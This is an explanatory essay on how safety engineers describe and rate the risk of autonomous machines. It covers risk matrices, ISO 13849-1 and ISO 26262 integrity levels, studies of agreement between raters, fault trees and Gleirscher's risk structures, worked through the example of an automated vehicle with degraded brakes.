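# Qualitative and probabilistic treatment of risk in the safety engineering of autonomous machines

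## What risk means and how engineers describe it

Safety engineers design machines that seldom hurt people or damage property, and gather evidence that such harm will be rare. They have long worked on presses, reactors and aircraft. More recently they have also worked on robot arms that share a workbench with people, delivery drones and automated vehicles, all of which choose many of their own actions. None of these machines is free of danger, so an engineer who calls one safe is making a claim about its risk and has to describe that risk in a form that other people can check.

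A qualitative description of risk sets out which dangerous events can happen, which can lead to others, and which are worse. A probabilistic description adds how often harm is likely to occur. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) presents a "qualitative treatment of risk" for autonomous robots and leaves probabilistic versions to later work. Researchers have not settled how much engineers lose by using only a qualitative description, or how useful the added numbers are.

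Three things can go wrong with an automated vehicle that drives through a city with nobody at the wheel, all taken from Gleirscher's examples. It can enter a near-collision, where it will crash unless it brakes or swerves in time. It can have a collision. Its brakes can also degrade, so that they still work but slow the vehicle less than its controller predicts. The brakes matter to the other two events because braking is the usual way out of a near-collision.

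### The basic vocabulary

The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Gleirscher also counts property damage as harm, and this broader definition is more useful for vehicles. A hazard is then any state or event that can lead to harm, such as degraded brakes or a near-collision.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, so a head-on collision at speed has high severity even for a vehicle that will never have one. Exposure is how often, or for how long, people or property are in a situation where the hazard could harm them. For example, a vehicle with bad brakes exposes nobody while it is in a locked depot. An ISO standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. *Safety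 of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of that standard, breaks the probability of harm down into exposure, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chances that people or equipment have to avoid or limit the harm.

Hazard and risk are easy to confuse in practice. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, although the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a liner. They expressed this in a rough equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded from it that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero.

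Not everyone uses the words this way. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the new Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to explain their own meaning.

### Risk as a set of triples

Kaplan and Garrick's own definition has lasted. They held that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triple (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of answers:

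R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N.

The damage need not be a single number. It can be a list with separate entries for deaths, injuries and property.

Engineers often use a shorter definition of risk, probability multiplied by consequences, which TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives alongside the triples. Kaplan and Garrick rejected it as misleading. In an invented example, one vehicle does €1,000 of damage once in ten years and another does €1,000,000 of damage once in ten thousand years. Both have an expected loss of €100 a year, but hardly anyone would call them equally risky. Kaplan and Garrick kept the information lost in the multiplication by sorting the scenarios by damage and plotting a "risk curve", which shows, for each level of damage x, the probability of suffering x or worse. Two designs may have no clear ranking. If one has more small accidents and fewer large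 ones, their curves cross, and somebody has to decide which difference matters more.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, had objected that every list of scenarios is incomplete and that the danger lies in the missing ones. Kaplan and Garrick added a category N + 1 for "other" scenarios and proposed to estimate its probability like any other, starting from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against any one option, since it affects them all. That argument seems inadequate for a new kind of machine. The analysis of human driving is also incomplete, but it rests on decades of accident records, and a new automated vehicle has nothing comparable.

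Without the probabilities, Kaplan and Garrick's triples become pairs of scenarios and their damage, and they called the set of these pairs the hazard. In their terms, a description of risk must include probabilities. Gleirscher instead treats risk as the *possibility* of undesired states, setting probabilities aside for simplicity. The disagreement is largely about terminology, but it is a useful reminder that a purely qualitative analysis leaves out how likely each scenario is.

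### Three things called "qualitative"

Engineers use the word "qualitative" for at least three methods, which have little in common beyond the absence of numerical probabilities.

**Ordinal ratings** sort hazards into ranked categories such as low, medium and high. The draft ISO standard, for instance, suggests grading injuries as slight, serious or fatal. A team rating the automated vehicle might give a collision high severity and low likelihood, and degraded brakes medium severity and low likelihood. The team would then look up each hazard's priority in a risk matrix, a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. These ratings show that high is worse than medium, but not by how much.

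**Structural models** describe which states and events can follow one another. For example, a vehicle driving normally can enter a near-collision, then either brake and return to normal driving or collide. Its brakes can degrade at any point, after which braking may fail to end a near-collision. The vehicle can also respond to the brake fault by pulling over and stopping, which leaves the brakes broken but makes the fault far less dangerous. Gleirscher's risk structures are models of this kind. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) defines risk qualitatively as the possibility of reaching an undesired state from a given state in finitely many steps, and quantitatively as the probability of doing so. A structural model can also support comparisons without numbers, such as that a near-collision is worse with degraded brakes than with sound ones.

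**Fixed rules built on worst-case assumptions** specify what the machine must do, given limits on what can happen. For example, a vehicle keeps a gap long enough to stop safely even if the car ahead brakes as hard as engineers think possible and the vehicle's own brakes deliver only the minimum force they allow for. As long as both assumptions hold, the vehicle does not run into the car ahead. If its brakes degrade below the assumed minimum, the guarantee no longer holds, and the vehicle has to keep a larger gap or stop. The worst case is always the worst within some stated range. The driving rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which Gleirscher discusses as related work, assume that other road users respond properly.

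A rating estimates likelihood coarsely, a structural model omits it, and a fixed rule replaces it with an assumption, so a criticism of one method need not apply to the others. For example, a rating scale may put both a broken leg and the deaths of a busload of passengers under "high severity". This is a serious flaw in the scale, but it does not affect whether a collision can follow a near-collision in the structural model, or the stopping distance used in the fixed rule. The structural model has a different weakness, since it treats a collision as possible whether it follows one near-collision in ten or one in ten million. A rating does include a rough estimate of likelihood, and the fixed rule excludes the collision under its assumptions. If traffic data then show that cars ahead sometimes brake harder than the engineers assumed, the fixed rule's guarantee fails, but the structural model's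 list of possible events does not change.

Credit does not transfer between methods either, so a formal proof about a structural model does not support a risk matrix in the same safety report. The separation has exceptions, because engineers can attach ratings to the states of a structural model, and objections to the ratings then apply to that part of the combination. A hazard that nobody thought of can also undermine any of the methods, though it can undermine a list of probabilities just as easily.

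### The same vehicle with probabilities

Let n be the number of near-collisions per hour of driving and d the share of driving time that the vehicle spends with degraded brakes. Let c be the probability that a near-collision ends in a collision when the brakes are sound, and c′ the same probability when they are degraded. Assume, to keep the illustration simple, that every collision begins as a near-collision and that near-collisions are equally frequent with good and bad brakes. Then

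collisions per hour = n[(1 − d)c + dc′].

The events are the same as in the structural model, but with the four added quantities an engineer can calculate how many collisions a repair would prevent. Eliminating brake degradation, for example, would prevent nd(c′ − c) collisions per hour. To get Kaplan and Garrick's triples, the engineer would split the collisions into types, each with its own probability and damage. Gleirscher distinguishes being struck by a following vehicle, running into a leading one and hitting an oncoming one head-on.

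The number c could be a long-run frequency, the fraction of near-collisions that end badly over a very large number of them. It could also be a degree of belief, which is how confident the engineers are, on their present evidence, that the next near-collision will end badly. Kaplan and Garrick reserved the word "probability" for the degree of belief and used frequency to calibrate it. A probability of 0.632, for example, is the confidence you would have that a blind draw from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce number 632 or lower. You can then use the same scale for an event that happens only once.

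They preferred to combine the readings. The frequency c exists, at least in a thought experiment with endless driving, but nobody knows its value, so the engineers use a probability distribution to describe their belief about it. They can then report that they are 90% confident that c is no higher than some figure. Kaplan called this the "probability of frequency" format and thought it the most useful way to express a risk.

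The format also separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, which would remain even if the engineers knew c exactly, because they still could not predict how the next near-collision would end. Epistemic uncertainty is their ignorance of c itself. More driving reduces this ignorance but not the chance variation. Kaplan listed "aleatory" among the terms for frequency and "epistemic" among the terms for belief. This pairing is useful but imprecise, because a degree of belief can reflect chance variation alone, as when someone who knows that a coin is fair holds a degree of belief of one half in heads.

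The two readings help resolve an apparent disagreement about missing data. A note in the draft ISO standard states that useful data and resources are limited, and that in many applications "only qualitative risk estimation is possible". Kaplan and Garrick, by contrast, wrote that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". ISO seems to mean figures calculated from records of failures and accidents, which a team may well lack, while Kaplan and Garrick meant degrees of belief, which a team can always write down. It is harder to say whether other people should rely on those degrees of belief. Kaplan and Garrick borrowed their answer from E. T. Jaynes, who argued that two reasoners with the same background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. His standard is for ideal reasoners and does not guarantee that two real teams of engineers would agree.

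### Random and systematic faults

Brakes can degrade because a seal wears out or because the software that controls them contains a mistake. A worn seal is a random fault. Seals of the same make fail at different times, and a record of many seals gives a usable failure rate. The software mistake is a systematic fault, which is a fault of specification, design or software that recurs whenever its conditions recur. Suppose the brake software misreads a wheel sensor during tight turns below freezing. Every vehicle in the fleet has the same error, so any that makes a tight turn on a freezing morning will fail. A second, independent brake circuit protects against a worn seal, but a second copy of the software would repeat the mistake.

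The distinction affects what a probability can refer to. A probability can clearly refer to how often the seal fails. For the software, it can refer to how often cold tight turns occur, or to the engineers' degree of belief that no such mistake exists.

Gleirscher distinguishes systematic from random faults by what engineers can find out about their causes. A systematic fault is one whose causes they can predict, reconstruct or reproduce, and a random fault is one whose causes they know only in part or not at all. His model represents a random fault through nondeterminism, so the same event sometimes leads to the hazard and sometimes does not, with no probability attached to either outcome. An undiagnosed software error therefore arguably looks random until somebody finds its trigger, so the label can depend on the state of the investigation as well as on the fault.

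The draft ISO standard lists component failures and design errors, including software errors, as separate causes of malfunction. It adds a newer cause, the unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence in a machine. This cause doesn't fit well into either category, because a controller that keeps learning after delivery can change before the same conditions recur.

### What autonomy changes

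When the brakes of an ordinary car fade, an alert driver may notice and try to stop the car. The draft ISO standard includes this in its description of risk, because human reflexes, experience and awareness all affect the possibility of avoiding harm. An automated vehicle has no driver to respond. Gleirscher argues that the machine must therefore handle the fault without human help, and that people may reasonably expect it to act at least as responsibly as a qualified driver. It has to detect that its brakes are weak, work out what that means for the traffic around it, and choose a response.

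It also has to do this in surroundings that its designers cannot list in full. Even a device as simple as an airbag involves many cases. Gleirscher considers that it can fail to release when needed or release when it should not, with different consequences in manual driving, automated driving and an actual collision. The number of tables grows quickly as situations, functions and hazards multiply. He accepts that a risk model will often label only some states as safe or dangerous. An engineer can identify dangerous states and permit all others, or prohibit every state until someone shows it to be safe. Gleirscher takes the first approach because the second can be too restrictive. The drawback is that unforeseen situations, which are common in city traffic, count as allowed.

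A risk model can also be used after the design is finished. An autonomous vehicle can carry the model on board, track which hazards are active, and use the model to select an action such as pulling over. Kaplan and Garrick had already counted awareness as a safeguard, since a hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it. Gleirscher expects engineers to fill in many of the tables at design time, for instance with risk matrices, and the machine to reassess some of them continuously as it drives.

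## Rating risks in categories

To rate a hazard in categories, engineers make a few rough judgements about it and look up the result. The most common tool for this is the risk matrix. An earlier survey found 108 tools for rating the risks of industrial machines, and almost half were two-dimensional matrices, according to Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah (2012), in *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery*. They give this small one as an example:

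| Severity of injury | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly harmful | trivial | tolerable | moderate |
| Harmful | tolerable | moderate | substantial |
| Extremely harmful | moderate | intolerable | intolerable |

Suppose a team is rating the risk of an automated vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing with degraded brakes. The team chooses a row for the severity of the injury, here "extremely harmful", and a column for its likelihood. If they choose "unlikely", the risk is "intolerable" and the design needs a safety measure, such as a monitor that detects weak brakes and makes the vehicle drive more slowly. The team then rates the hazard again. If they now consider the injury "highly unlikely", the residual risk is "moderate", and someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

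ISO 12100, the machinery standard that is the source of the definitions of harm and hazard above, lists what a team must consider but does not require a matrix or any other particular tool. Other standards are stricter, and in them the rating determines how reliable a safety function must be.

### Risk graphs and integrity levels

ISO 13849-1, now in its fourth edition (2023), covers the parts of a machine's control system that protect people. It offers a risk graph, which replaces the grid with three either-or questions. Is the likely injury slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning irreversible or fatal? Are people exposed to the hazard seldom and briefly, or often and for long? Can they avoid the harm under some conditions, or hardly at all? The answers lead to a "required performance level" from a, the least demanding, to e:

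| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

The team answers as though the safety function did not exist yet, because the answers determine how reliable it must be. For example, a driverless truck might carry pallets through a factory, with automatic braking as its safety function. Being run over would cause serious injury, and people walk the aisles all day. The braking function needs level d if the truck is slow and easy to see, because people can usually step aside, and level e if the truck comes round blind corners.

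Road vehicles have their own standard, ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out its scheme, which uses three judgements:

- Severity runs from S1 (light and moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones).
- Exposure runs from E1 (a situation most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (one that occurs on almost every drive).
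- Controllability runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid the harm) through C2 (at least 90%) to C3 (fewer than 90%).

Each scale also has a class 0, for hazards that need no further rating. The ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of "QM", below A, means that ordinary quality management is enough.

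In the standard's table of 36 combinations, the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Adding the numbers would make no sense if they showed only the order of the classes. It is defensible for controllability, where the classes differ by roughly a factor of ten (at most 1 person in 100 fails to avoid the harm, then at most 1 in 10), and for exposure, where the classes also rise in large steps. Adding the numbers is then a rough way of multiplying the underlying quantities. Including severity in the sum is harder to justify because the definitions don't show how much worse S3 is than S2.

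In an illustrative rating of the degraded brakes, hitting a pedestrian at city speed is S3, and exposure is E4 because pedestrians cross ahead of a city vehicle on almost every drive. If a driver is present and about 95% of drivers would notice the weak brakes and still avoid the collision, controllability is C2. The total is 9, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, avoiding the collision depends on the pedestrian jumping clear, so controllability is C3 and the level rises to ASIL D. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies the scheme to a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders without human supervision.

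Exposure, one of the three judgements in ISO 26262, is how often the traffic situation occurs. None of the three is an estimate of how often the brakes will fail. The rating determines how hard the engineers must work to prevent that failure.

### The numbers behind the letters

The letters look purely qualitative, but in the machinery standards each one sets a numerical band for the rate at which the safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems (second edition, 2010), does the same with four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that operate often or continuously, the bands line up as follows:

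| ISO 13849-1 performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 level |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 |
| none | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 |

For functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability that they fail when needed. The permitted range is between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ for SIL 1 and falls to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4.

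These schemes are therefore hybrids that turn categories into a permitted failure rate. The factory truck at level d may have up to one dangerous brake-control failure per million hours. At 5,000 hours a year, that is one failure in 200 years for a single truck, or one a year in a fleet of 200. It matters a great deal whether two teams would choose the same categories, because each choice can have a large numerical effect. With frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance, changing the injury from "slight" to "serious" moves the requirement from c to e and lowers the highest permitted failure rate by a factor of 30.

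The bands are failure rates for one safety function, not injury rates or numerical targets for the whole vehicle. They make most sense for random faults, such as worn parts. For systematic faults, the standards mainly prescribe ways of working. For example, in the ISO 26262 requirements for testing software units, which Khastgir and colleagues reproduce, tests that deliberately inject faults are "recommended" for ASIL A to C and "highly recommended" for D. Comparing the code with the model it came from becomes "highly recommended" at C. Nobody has to state a failure rate for the code. The extra work at higher ASILs is expensive, and Khastgir and colleagues warn that this cost pushes the industry towards lower ones.

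### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked what a matrix must look like if its ratings are to agree with a numerical risk, which he took to be probability multiplied by severity. He set three conditions for a matrix whose lowest cells are green and highest cells red, with other colours between. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post about his argument, summarises them in a line each:

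- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell must be numerically greater than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small increase in probability and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: as far as possible, risks of equal size must have the same colour.

These requirements rule out many designs. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the risk changes along that edge, so a point just inside the red cell at the low-risk end has a smaller risk than a point just inside the green cell at the high-risk end. That violates weak consistency, so red and green cells can never share an edge. A red cell also can't lie in the lowest probability band if that band reaches down to zero, because the cell would contain risks arbitrarily close to zero, some of them smaller than risks in a green cell. The same argument excludes red cells from the lowest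 severity band.

For a three-by-three matrix with evenly spaced bands, only one colouring meets all of Cox's conditions. The cell with the highest probability and severity is red, every cell in the lowest band of either scale is green, and the remaining three are yellow. A "highly unlikely" death is then green, as is a "highly unlikely" scratch. Many engineers would reject that matrix, and it is fair to see this as a problem with the bands as well as with the engineers' judgment.

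The example matrix above fails betweenness if "tolerable" counts as green and "intolerable" as red. A hazard at the top of both the "highly unlikely" and "harmful" ranges is tolerable. If its likelihood and severity both rise slightly, it becomes "unlikely" and "extremely harmful", which is intolerable, skipping "moderate" and "substantial". Published matrices often have similar faults. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, described a review in which most of the papers contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

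### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Even a matrix with sensible colours can put two hazards in the wrong order. Take a two-by-two matrix with probability and severity both running from 0 to 1 and both cut at 0.5. A hazard rates high if it is above the cut on both scales, medium if it is above on one, and low otherwise. The numbers are invented:

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Rating | Product |
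|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape while parking | 0.7 | 0.05 | medium | 0.035 |
| Collision at a junction | 0.375 | 0.375 | low | 0.14 |

The low-rated hazard has four times the risk of the medium-rated one. The matrix rates the scrape as medium because its probability is above 0.5, without accounting for its severity being almost zero.

This could be an unlucky pair. But suppose that severe hazards are rarer, so that all the hazards lie on the line

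probability = 0.75 − severity.

The risk is then s(0.75 − s), where s is the severity. It is greatest at s = 0.375 and falls towards both ends. The low-rated hazards have s between 0.25 and 0.5 and risks from 0.125 to about 0.141. Every medium-rated hazard lies nearer one of the ends and has a risk below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of a medium and a low hazard in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly. This happens because severity and probability are negatively correlated, so a hazard that is high on one scale tends to be low on the other, and the low value doesn't reduce its rating enough.

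Cox called risk matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, and Eight to Late (2009) notes that such correlations are common in practice. They are likely in safety engineering because designers first remove hazards that are both frequent and severe, so the remaining hazards are mostly either frequent and minor or rare and severe.

The two-by-two matrix does better without any correlation, but still poorly. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, two hazards chosen at random get the same rating three times in eight. One rates high and the other low only one time in eight, and this is the only case where the order is certain to be right. In the other half of cases, the ratings differ but the order may be wrong. Cox concluded that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs.

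One defence of risk matrices is that multiplying probability by severity is the wrong test of their rankings. Kaplan and Garrick also rejected that multiplication, and a team may deliberately treat a rare catastrophe as worse than its expected loss. This could justify a matrix that ranks a rare accident that kills many people above frequent bruises of equal expected harm. It does not justify the ranking in the example above, where the overrated hazard is a parking scrape.

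Better scales are a stronger defence. If each band covers a factor of ten in probability or severity, and the rating is the sum of the two band numbers, all hazards with the same rating lie within a factor of 100 of one another. When two hazards have neighbouring ratings, the lower-rated one can still be larger, but by less than a factor of ten. Hazards two ratings apart are always in the right order. The two-by-two matrix has no such limits, because a medium hazard can have a severity arbitrarily close to zero. Well-designed scales therefore remove the worst reversals, provided that they have a lowest value and that someone can put hazards in the right bands.

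Defenders also argue that a matrix is only for screening. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices as a quick way to see the most significant issues without swamping senior managers with detail. Screening needs much less accuracy than ranking, and in a matrix that meets weak consistency, every red hazard at least carries more risk than every green one. Screening with a matrix seems right for a first meeting about a new vehicle, as long as the team looks again at hazards it rated low. But Pickering's *Risk Matrices* lists other common uses, including justifying a proposal and demonstrating that a control works. If two repairs each move a hazard from "intolerable" to "moderate", the matrix shows them as equal even if one prevents fifty times as much harm. Cox argued that engineers cannot allocate safety budgets effectively from such categories, and neither the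 screening defence nor better scales answer that objection. The screening defence doesn't apply to ISO 13849-1 or ISO 26262, because in those standards the rating sets the requirement.

### Whether different tools agree

Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah tested how much the choice of tool affects risk ratings. They applied each of 31 tools from standards, guides and companies to the same 20 hazardous situations with real machines. Two teams of researchers rated every situation independently, then settled their few differences by discussion, so that the remaining variation was between the tools. To compare scales of different lengths, they converted each rating into a percentage of the tool's highest level.

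The 31 tools rated the same 20 situations very differently, and each tool's average rating fell between 37.5% and 91.7%. Sixteen of the situations received the lowest possible rating from at least one tool and the highest possible from at least one other. In one situation, a robot that feeds a lathe could strike a worker who is changing a tool. Sixteen of the 31 tools gave this situation their highest rating, and one gave it its lowest. A situation involving a driverless vehicle in a factory received the highest rating from three tools and the lowest from three others.

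The percentages exaggerate some of this because the conversion gives tools with fewer levels a higher minimum score. A tool with two levels cannot score below 50%, whereas one with five levels can score 20%. The counts of highest and lowest ratings don't have this distortion, and they are still concerning.

Much of the disagreement had identifiable causes. In the tool that gave the robot its lowest rating, the top severity level covered only accidents with several deaths, which are rare with factory machines. Seven tools had jumps between neighbouring cells, like the one in the example matrix. A risk graph from an ISO guide had only two levels of severity, so losing a fingertip counted the same as dying, and 15 of its 24 outcomes were low ratings. The ISO 13849-1 graph has the same two levels, reversible and irreversible injury, so it also rates a lost fingertip as severely as a death. More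 detailed tools were no better. Those with two inputs averaged 68.8%, and those with the four inputs that ISO lists averaged 68.3%.

In response, Gauthier and colleagues proposed that a tool should have three to five levels of severity and at least four levels of risk, that neighbouring cells should differ by at most one level, and that a single death should be enough for the top rating. These rules would remove several of the oddities they found. However, the researchers didn't show that tools built this way would agree with each other, and a later study with ordinary users gives reasons to doubt that they would.

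### Whether different people agree

In *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery*, Gauthier, Chinniah and colleagues (2018) gave 25 people with experience in machine safety four of the same situations, including the robot and the driverless factory vehicle. Each person rated every situation on six scales for severity and five for the probability of harm, in a random order, in a session of about three hours. Most of the scales had a known flaw, such as vague or overlapping definitions, but the researchers identified no flaw in one severity scale and one probability scale.

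The measure of agreement was the share of people who chose the most popular level. It averaged 83% for severity but only 49% for probability. Severity scales had fewer levels on average, which makes agreement easier, but that cannot fully explain the gap. The two severity scales with three levels averaged 89% and 86%, while the probability scale with three levels reached 52%.

Better wording improved agreement on severity. Agreement was 70% with the scale that used "minor injury" in two different levels and 89% with the scale without flaws. A two-level scale reached 90%, which shows how easily a crude scale can produce agreement. Many participants found the choice constraining, though, and one objected that it put a simple fracture on the same level as death. The two-level scale failed to produce agreement only for the factory vehicle, where the likely injury was a bruise or simple fracture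 and the group split 60 to 40.

Better wording had no visible effect on agreement about probability. The scale without flaws defined its levels by how often harm was likely in the machine's life cycle, for example "at least once" or "several times", and agreement on it was just 46%. It had six levels, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Still, the result suggests that tying the categories to real frequencies may not solve the problem. Frequencies do make it clearer what a person means by "unlikely". One participant, faced with a scale of undefined words, wrote: "Hesitation between possible and probable… it is the same thing." But people who understand the scale can still disagree about how often a robot's controller will fail.

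The main finding is that experienced people given the same description of the same machine often disagree about how likely harm is. Supporters of matrices can reasonably reply that risks still have to be assessed when data are scarce. *Risk Assessment in Safety of Machinery* itself defends ordinal scales as a simple and systematic aid when numbers are not readily available. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reviews ways of showing on the diagram how uncertain a rating is, which would at least make a weak judgement visible. Teams that calculate probabilities also disagree with one another, so dropping the categories would not by itself produce agreement.

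### Experts rate a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues ran a similar test, applying the ISO 26262 scheme to a driverless passenger pod with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 km/h. Twelve automotive safety practitioners from Europe and North America worked in three groups of four over four 25-minute rounds. They rated two events, the pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking when it should not. Some participants changed groups after the first and third rounds, and before the third round everyone received rules for judging severity and controllability from quantities such as speed and distance.

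In the first round, the three groups gave three different levels for each event, from A to C for the collision and from QM to B for the braking. In the second, two groups rated the collision C, which requires highly demanding development work, and the other rated it QM, which carries no special requirements. All three groups chose S3 for severity in that round, so they differed only on exposure and controllability. As with the factory machines, people agreed on how bad the accident would be but not on how likely it was.

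The rules did not help at first. In the third round all three groups again disagreed about both events. In the fourth they agreed on ASIL A for the unintended braking but still differed by up to two levels on the collision. Khastgir and colleagues read this as a sign that rules can improve reliability. The evidence for that is thin, because there was no comparison group without rules, and by the fourth round everyone had discussed the same two events three times. The agreement was also partly accidental. One group had rated the braking S2 and the others S1, but the groups' different class numbers happened to add up to the same level. The researchers had supplied no rule for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied a lot.

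More complete rules might well bring the groups' ratings closer together, and Khastgir and colleagues planned to add one for exposure. But the groups could agree and still be wrong. One of the rules covers a pod that can brake hard and is less than six metres and less than one second from an obstacle. It assigns C2 below 11 km/h and C1, the more controllable class, between 11 and 16 km/h. If all twelve participants had followed this rule exactly, they would have agreed that the pod is harder to control at 10 km/h than at 15 km/h. The researchers had told the participants not to question the rules and left their validity to later work.

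## Modelling risk as states and events without probabilities

People who rate hazards in categories disagree mostly about how likely harm is. A structural model does not estimate this likelihood, but it can still give definite results, including some that a list of ratings would not show.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The fault tree is one of the most widely used structural models. The engineer starts from one undesired event, the top event, and works backwards through its causes to basic events, which the analysis does not break down further. Gates connect the events. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

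As an illustration, suppose a vehicle has two brake circuits and the top event is that it cannot brake at all. This happens only if both circuits fail. Circuit 1 fails if its seal leaks (a) or the power supply fails (p). Circuit 2 fails if its own seal leaks (b) or the power supply fails, because both circuits use the same supply. So

no braking = (a or p) and (b or p).

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: a with b, a with p, p with b, and p alone. The two that combine a leak with a power failure add nothing, because the power failure is enough without the leak. That leaves

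no braking = (a and b) or p.

The minimal cut sets of this tree are {a, b} and {p}. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together suffice to cause the top event, but no longer suffice if any one of them is removed. Gleirscher writes a whole fault tree as one logical statement that the top event occurs if every event in at least one minimal cut set occurs.

This result is useful even though it uses no numbers. The second circuit protects against a leaking seal but not against a power failure, which disables both circuits at once. If each circuit had its own power supply, the tree would have four minimal cut sets with two events each, and no single failure could disable the brakes. The number of events in a cut set is only a rough guide to its importance, though, since one very rare event can be less likely than two common ones together. Engineers who have probabilities for the basic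 events start from the same list of cut sets but can compare them properly.

Ordinary fault trees ignore the order of events. Suppose the second circuit is a backup, and a switch activates it when the first circuit fails. The vehicle loses its brakes if the switch breaks before the first circuit does, but not if it breaks afterwards, because the backup is already active. Dynamic fault trees record this order, and use minimal cut sequences in place of minimal cut sets.

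An ordinary fault tree shows how one undesired event can arise, but not how the system can recover from it. An automated vehicle can often recover from a hazard, so the engineers who design its controller need a model that includes the vehicle's responses. Dangers can also arise in traffic when no part has failed, and other methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis, start from this possibility.

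### Risk factors

Gleirscher's risk structures use the causal logic of fault trees and add responses and severity. The basic unit is the risk factor, which is one hazard modelled as a small machine with three phases. The factor is inactive when the hazard is absent and active when it is present. It is mitigated when the machine has made the hazard less dangerous without removing it. Five kinds of event move a factor from one phase to another:

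| Event | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangerment | inactive | active | the brakes degrade |
| Mitigation | active | mitigated | the vehicle pulls over and stops |
| Recovery | mitigated | inactive | a workshop repairs the brakes |
| Renewed endangerment | mitigated | active | the vehicle drives off unrepaired |
| Direct mitigation | active | inactive | braking ends a near-collision |

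Three more kinds of event, one for each phase, leave the phase as it is.

Each factor also has a phase order and a severity interval. The phase order ranks active as worse than the other two phases. The basic template does not rank inactive against mitigated, but an engineer can add that ranking where the application justifies it. The severity interval runs from the least to the most severe consequences the engineer expects if the factor becomes and stays active. For example, Gleirscher and colleagues give a near-collision an interval of 5 to 18 "negativity units" and a collision one of 10 to 20.

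Few hazards need all of these events. A near-collision usually goes straight from active to inactive, but an aircraft that runs out of fuel must pass through the mitigated phase, because it has to make an emergency landing before anyone can refuel it. Some factors have no mitigation. Gleirscher calls these final, and they determine where the model ends. Which factors are final can change as the design improves. A collision is final in a model of a car without airbags, but it stops being final when the designers add them.

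### From factors to risk states

A risk state is the combination of the current phases of all the risk factors. If each factor has three phases, n factors give 3ⁿ states. Two factors give 9 states, six give 729, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Parallel composition combines factors, or whole models built by different teams. Suppose one team models near-collisions and degraded brakes, and another models degraded brakes and collisions. Each model has 9 states, so there are 81 pairs of states. Composition keeps only the 27 pairs in which both models have the brakes in the same phase, and these are the 3³ states of the three factors together.

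Every factor must be able to react to every event, even if it only stays in its present phase. For instance, hard braking can end a near-collision and leave the condition of the brakes unchanged. For deterministic factors, in which each event has one outcome, this requirement ensures that the combined model never gets stuck because one factor cannot respond. Determinism also matters when two analyses overlap. Gleirscher claimed in 2019 that combining any model with a copy of itself changes nothing, but the 2021 article limits the claim to deterministic models. This restriction makes sense because two copies of a nondeterministic model could respond differently to the same event.

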